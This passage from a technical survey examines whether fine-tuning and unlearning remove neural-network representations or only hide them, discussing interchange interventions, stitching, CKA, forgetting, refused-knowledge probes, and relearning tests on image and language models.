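Swapping one direction in the feed-forward block had the intended effect, even though swapping everything in the block did not. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output. Similarly, in the small example, removing neuron 1 from the direction leaves only neuron 4, and swapping neuron 4 does nothing. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and further tests supported the view that the model uses it.

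In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small network, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that this concession doesn't extend to the cases found in practice, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model. The dispute is partly about which coordinates are privileged, and the layout of a transformer gives some reason to keep its components separate.

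#### When a part does more than the whole

Dormant pathways are one way a learned direction can have too large an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account. If we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

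This happens even in the ordinary copied successor, with the readout (0, 0, 1, 0). If c is −1 in the receiving input and +1 in the source, and n is the same, we get:

| What we swap | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | +2.00 |
| Neuron 3 | +2.00 |
| Direction (0.38, 0, 0.92, 0) | +2.41 |
| Everything except that direction | −0.41 |

Neuron 3 is the correct answer, but the tilted direction scores higher because the two inputs also differ in neuron 1, and tilting towards it increases the amount we transfer. Optimizing for larger effects will therefore select the tilted direction.

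DAS usually has such an objective, because it trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired output becomes more likely. In one test on film reviews, swapping a single DAS direction in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect in the last layer close to that target. Deeper inside the networks, DAS with cross-entropy also produced effects at sites where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

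A rise in a DAS score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on a representation more than before. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the score with the effect of swapping the whole activation, because the swap involves no training. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small scores 141%, compared with 124% for the whole-activation swap, so the objective used to train the direction may have inflated its score.

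The reference can be too low if the relevant information is in several places. In the film reviews, two words expressed the sentiment. Swapping the activation at either word changed the output only about half as much as swapping the whole layer, because the model still used the other word. So a small effect at one token position doesn't show that fine-tuning has made the representation there useless.

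### Maps that can fit any network

DAS normally restricts its map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every neural network passes the interchange test for every algorithm that solves the same task.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any output, each layer has some activation that produces it. An activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the output the algorithm predicts and supply an activation that produces it. Because the map itself computes the prediction, the test gives no information about how the network normally computes.

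Their experiments came close to this extreme. They used the same name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues, with Pythia language models of different sizes. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model improved.

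The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that we could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on inputs they had not used to train the maps, so memorisation of the training pairs can't explain their results.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem but assumes that the network represents the property linearly, which may be false for some properties. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because the interchange test itself gives no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

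Fine-tuning makes the choice of map easier because the successor started as a copy of the base model. We can first try the base model's subspace unchanged, then a new rotation, then a more general linear map, and report the simplest one that works. As a baseline, we can fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialised network of the same size. If the map works there too, its success with the fine-tuned network is not evidence that the representation persisted.

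### Activations outside the natural range

An intervention can combine values that never occur together. The small network's four inputs cover every combination of c and n, so swapping c always produces an activation that one of the four inputs also produces. If c and n were equal on every natural input, the same swap would produce (1, −1, 0, 0), which no natural input produces. Later layers might respond to that activation in ways that have no role in the network's ordinary behaviour.

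Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. If the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point √2r from the centre, outside the circle. They prove a similar result for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also compared natural and altered activations in three real settings, using DAS, sparse autoencoders and the difference between class averages. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

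This doesn't invalidate every intervention. A change along directions that later layers ignore can't affect the output, so it is harmless for claims about the output. The dangerous changes activate a hidden pathway, such as the one through neuron 4, and still produce the predicted output. A change with no effect on the output may also alter layers in between, which matters for claims about those layers.

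One remedy is to add a term to the DAS objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and reduced the difference between the two without making the interventions less accurate. They present this as only a first step toward a solution.

The problem is more serious for cross-model patching, because activations from one model may be unusual for the other from the start. In the stretched successor, neuron 1 is 3c. If we copy its activation into the base network, the output is 3c, which has the right sign but is three times the usual size. In a deeper network, this could disrupt later layers even though both models represent c equally well. A failed transfer is better evidence that the representation was lost if the transfer still fails after we match the scale of the activations.

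### Good stitching with a low CKA

Two layers can have a low CKA and still be easy to stitch together. For the successor with the activation (c + 5n, n, 0, 0), for example, a linear map that subtracts 5n from neuron 1 makes the stitched network exactly right.

Good stitching with a low CKA is not a reason to distrust stitching, because the two scores measure different things. CKA compares all the distances between inputs. Stitching tests only whether the receiver can get the information it uses, and the map may undo any distortion of the geometry. We should expect this combination after a compensated change that stretches or mixes directions.

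The result also depends on what T can do. If T can only rotate the activation (c + 5n, n, 0, 0), any rotation that removes n from the readout also shrinks c to about a fifth of its size, so the output has the right sign but the wrong scale. A stitching score therefore needs a description of the map, just as a claim about geometry needs a list of allowed transformations.

Similar geometry generally makes stitching easier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* derives an upper bound on the stitching error from the alignment between two models' tables of input similarities. But CKA can stay high even when a weak property disappears, and no stitching map can recover a property the source has lost.

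## If a behaviour disappears, has the representation gone too?

When fine-tuning ends a behaviour, the representation behind it may be intact, moved or gone. For example, the small network can stop outputting c in three ways. The readout can switch from neuron 1 to neuron 2, the plane of neurons 1 and 2 can rotate by 90 degrees so that an unchanged readout receives −n instead of c, or c can disappear from the hidden layer.

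| Cause | Activation | Readout | Accuracy on c | With the original readout | With a refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout moved | (c, n, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept rotated | (−n, c, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Concept erased | (0, n, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three networks are right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Restoring the original readout repairs only the network whose readout moved. Fitting a new readout repairs that network and the rotated one. The original readout is in effect a frozen probe, and the new one is a refitted probe.

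### Lost capacity and misaligned readouts

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a more general account of these causes for networks that learn one task after another. They treat an activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors, a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)φᵢ, where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the input x and φᵢ is its vector. In the small network, c has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and n has (0, 1, 0, 0). Training on a new task can rotate or rescale each vector.

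If the later layers don't adapt to such a change, they read the wrong signal. Masip and colleagues call this *readout misalignment*, and a new readout can correct it. The change can also reduce a feature's *allocated capacity*, which measures how much of its direction it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

The sum includes feature i, so its capacity Cᵢ is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all others. Cᵢ falls when feature i overlaps with other features, or when it fades relative to a feature it overlaps with. According to Masip and colleagues, later layers can't recover lost capacity.

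That is too strong for a layer with spare neurons. When the activation is (c+5n, n, 0, 0), the capacity of c is only 1/26, or 0.04, but the readout (1, −5, 0, 0) still recovers c exactly. No linear readout can recover c exactly if its vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose a third property m, also +1 or −1, moves onto neuron 1, so that the activation is (c+m, n, 0, 0). The capacity of c is higher, at 0.5, but neuron 1 is zero whenever c and m differ, so c is unreadable on half of the inputs. Large models probably have many such conflicts, because they seem to represent more features than they have neurons.

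#### Which features a new task changes

To see when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analyse a model with the output ŷ = w · Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ, where w is the readout. Gradient descent with learning rate η on a new task with targets y changes feature i's vector, on average, by

Δφᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] w.

E is the average over the new task's inputs. A feature therefore moves along the new readout, by an amount that depends on how its presence correlates with the error. Masip and colleagues split this average into three ingredients:

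E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] = Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ,

where γⱼ = w · φⱼ is the readout's reliance on feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, and βᵢ is the average of yfᵢ, which is high if the feature predicts the new target.

In the best case, the old task's features never occur in the new task. Then fᵢ is always zero and the vectors don't move, much as activations for unfamiliar inputs stay in place under feature distortion, though weight decay can still shrink the vectors. In the worst case, the old features are active but the new task requires them to contribute differently. If the small network starts a new task with the readout (1, 0, 0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the vector for c still has length 1 after one step if c is absent. If c is present, its length falls to 0.9 when the target is n and to 0.8 when the target is −c.

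The target −c causes the largest step, but training on it also favours keeping the representation of c, whereas training on n does not. This may help explain why earlier studies found the most forgetting between moderately similar tasks, which share features but use them differently.

Forgetting has another cause when a single classifier covers the classes of all tasks. Each new example has a target of zero for every old class, and Masip and colleagues show that this adds a term to the update that suppresses the features the old classes rely on.

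#### Experiments

Masip and colleagues trained the model on five regression tasks in sequence. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but informative in only one. The old features then both faded and overlapped more. Adding readouts made this worse, because each feature then had fewer directions in which no readout affected it. Adding layers made it much worse. When each task had separate features, deep networks lost little capacity but still forgot, apparently because the old features had grown and the old readouts no longer matched their size. A new readout could in principle correct that mismatch.

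Masip and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate classifier for each pair, and followed its features with a crosscoder. Accuracy on old pairs fell. The features' directions overlapped about as much as before, but their vectors became shorter (fading) and the old classifiers read them less well. The researchers then built new classifiers from the current feature vectors, weighting each feature by its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped on the others, so they conclude that fading was the main cause.

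This conclusion is uncertain, because a hand-built readout is only one of many possible ones. A faded feature such as 0.2c is still perfectly readable if nothing interferes with it. A classifier refitted on the old images would have been a stronger test. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not checked how much the results depend on the crosscoder.

### Old abilities under a thin layer

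In an influential earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities. They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one setting, the task was to count the letter a in nearly all the pretraining examples and b in 0.1% of them. They then fine-tuned the model to count b in strings that often contained exactly one more b than a.

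The fine-tuned model did well only on strings with this pattern, as it would if it still counted a's and added one. Jain and colleagues call such an added step a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and harmed its performance on the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model in most settings. They failed more often when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and b's had been rare in pretraining.

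Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count *a* again. The models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, but needed about 3,000 if it had been rare. A control that had learned to count *b* but never *a* took 4,500 steps, so the models had only a modest advantage over it when *b* had been rare.

They repeated the experiment with language models trained on simple children's stories. Some models learned to write plot twists and then learned not to. The control never saw a twist in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories with a twist as each model was then trained to write twists. It includes only the removal method that brought twists down to the control's starting level. The other methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so those models had less to relearn.

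| Training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned to write them faster than the control learned to, but the control caught up. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, which suggests each may come from only about 16 stories. The loss curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

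### Information that a model declines to state

Refusal is a natural place to look for such hidden knowledge. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested three chat models on questions they usually refuse, such as an occupation's average rate of substance abuse. Each model processed a neutral sentence that only named the occupation, country or person. A linear probe predicted the number the same model gives when it does answer, using the activation at the last token.

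For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the probes' predictions correlated with the answers at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The predictions were less accurate for the two smaller models. Probes trained on the base models and applied unchanged to the chat models often did about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves, but they often failed for political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that instruction tuning can leave in place representations of information that the model refuses to give.

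They also argue that the models use this information, because the probes' predictions agreed with the models' choices between pairs of items. For two questions about occupations, the rank correlation was above 0.7. This correlation doesn't establish use, because an activation for "nurse" contains a lot of information about nurses, and both the probe and the model could infer an answer from it without any stored value for the attribute. Showing that the models use the information would require intervening on the activations along the probe's direction.

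The labels are the models' own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. The probes therefore show that the activations predict what a model would say, but not that the model knows a hidden fact.

### Unlearning and the model that never learned

Developers who use unlearning want the representation to disappear along with the behaviour. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested whether it does in image classifiers that were made to forget one class. After unlearning, they refitted a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class.

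| Model | Own output, CIFAR-10 | Refitted probe, CIFAR-10 | Refitted probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB (pushes outputs away from the original model's) | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ (raises the loss on the class) | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |

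The random-label model's output loses the class completely, though its features keep almost all of it. Gao and colleagues trace this to a change in the last layer, like the moved readout in the small network. In a well-trained classifier, the weights for each class point towards the average activation of that class. After unlearning, this still held for the other classes, but the forgotten class's weights no longer lined up with its average. With most methods, changing only the last layer, which leaves every feature unchanged, was enough to bring accuracy on the class to zero.

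The last row of the table shows that a new classifier can identify the class 77% of the time from the features of a network that never saw it. The features that network learned for other animals and vehicles evidently separate the new class too. A probe accuracy of 75% after SCRUB is therefore no evidence that anything survived, but 92.5% after random labels is. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network's probe is more accurate than the original's, so none of the probe results there can establish survival.

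*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate an unlearned model. Comparing it with the original measures how much it has changed, while comparing it with models retrained without the data tests whether it resembles a model that never learned that data. The paper uses several retrained models because training runs vary.

By this standard, a model can also forget too much. Gao and colleagues developed a method that ties each class's weights to its average activation, so that the change can't be confined to the last layer. In its most effective version, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31%, compared with 77% for the retrained network. That is useful if the aim is to make the class hard to recognise, but the features don't resemble those of a network that never learned the class.

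Comparisons of overall geometry also suggest that unlearning changes representations too little. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), most unlearned image classifiers had representations more similar to the original model's than to a retrained model's, as measured by CKA. But CKA can miss a weak trace of the forgotten class, so these results are little evidence of whether one remains.

#### Reversible and irreversible forgetting in language models

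In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured language models' activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after further training. When a model was trained to forget a single set of texts, the CKA similarity between its activations and the original model's stayed close to 1 in every layer, and further training on those texts restored most of the lost accuracy.

Larger changes could be permanent. The table shows three runs on Yi-6B. The distance is how far the activations moved within the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over layers and measured before any relearning.

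| Run | Accuracy on forgotten texts: original, unlearned, relearned | Accuracy on other texts: original, unlearned, relearned | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, lower learning rate | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 100 requests, higher learning rate | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% | 133.2 |
| 50 requests, only influential weights updated | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% | 11.8 |

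In the first two runs, the model looks ruined after unlearning, but it can still recover in one of them. The distance can be used to distinguish the two runs before relearning starts, but accuracy can't.

Xu and colleagues describe the third run as seemingly irreversible forgetting without general collapse, which is the goal of unlearning. However, its distance is almost the same as that of the run that recovered completely. In the first two runs the model relearned on the forgotten texts, but in the third it relearned only on other texts, so its forgetting might have been reversible with different data. Xu and colleagues say the distance is predictive only when comparing runs with the same relearning data and budget.

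### What fast relearning proves

Retraining a model on the forgotten texts teaches it the material again, so fast relearning could mean that the representation survived, or only that the model had a good starting point.

In the small network, the two cases can relearn at exactly the same speed. Let b be the weight that brings c into neuron 1 and v the readout weight, so the output is bvc. We train both weights so that the network outputs c, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, and count the steps until the output reaches 0.9c.

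| Starting point | b | v | Refitted probe for c | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c represented, readout lost | 1 | 0 | 100% | 15 |
| c erased, readout kept | 0 | 1 | 50% | 15 |
| Never trained, small random weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 34 |

Swapping b and v doesn't change the output, so the first two networks learn equally fast, although only one of them represents c. The probe can tell these two apart, but it also succeeds on the untrained network, whose neuron 1 already carries a little of c by accident. We therefore need both learning speed and the probe to distinguish the three cases.

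A network's weights can also retain what it needs to compute c when its activations contain no trace of c. Suppose neuron 1 applies ReLU, and fine-tuning lowers its bias until its output is always zero. No probe on that layer can find c, but raising the bias again brings c back. Something similar may happen in language models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts the activations for harmful prompts, even though the information is still recoverable.

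#### Comparing models with the same outputs

The best control for testing whether a representation has survived is a model that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this control with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. One model had learned English and Korean, and another, the *oracle*, had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They also trained a randomly initialised model to match the oracle's outputs.

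All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the randomly initialised one learned at about the oracle's speed. Arithmetic experiments in which multiplication and division were the removed skills gave the same result. General knowledge of language can't explain the difference, because the oracle had that too. Something specific to the earlier training had survived in the weights without visibly affecting the outputs.

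The experiment doesn't reveal where the trace is. As in the small network, it could be a hidden representation of Korean, or later weights that are ready to use one. We could narrow this down by fitting the same probes to each layer of the formerly bilingual model and the oracle.

Comparing an unlearned model with an oracle, a model retrained without the forgotten class, can also reverse the conclusion about whether information survived. In *UNO* (2025), which covers models that generate images, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits regained less of the forgotten class than the oracle learned in the same number of steps, but every one trained on photographs of faces regained more. The result for faces suggests that information survived. The result for digits shows resistance to relearning, but the information may still be there, since unlearning may have made those weights harder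 to train.

#### Testing facts that the training data can't teach

Retraining a large language model from scratch without the material is usually too expensive. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, they fine-tune the model on some and test it on the rest. If the model can again recall the facts it wasn't fine-tuned on, those facts must still have been in the weights.

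Their definition of removal is correspondingly strict. It requires the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) to be zero, where Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) are the weights after unlearning. This means the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, if the answer had been different.

None of the tested methods came close to removing facts learned in pretraining. Retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because it counts correct guesses. If the original scored 50% on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is half of the original's accuracy.

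The form of the retraining text may also affect what comes back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), texts with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten ones restored more than texts on the same topic. A model that recovers quickly on structurally similar texts may mainly have regained a way of answering, so the choice of text affects how much seems to have survived. An oracle trained on the same texts would show how much of the recovery the structure alone can produce.

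It also matters when the model learned the knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looked more robust for invented birthdays, which they had added by fine-tuning, than for facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge in models that process both images and text. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore underestimate how much pretrained knowledge would survive.
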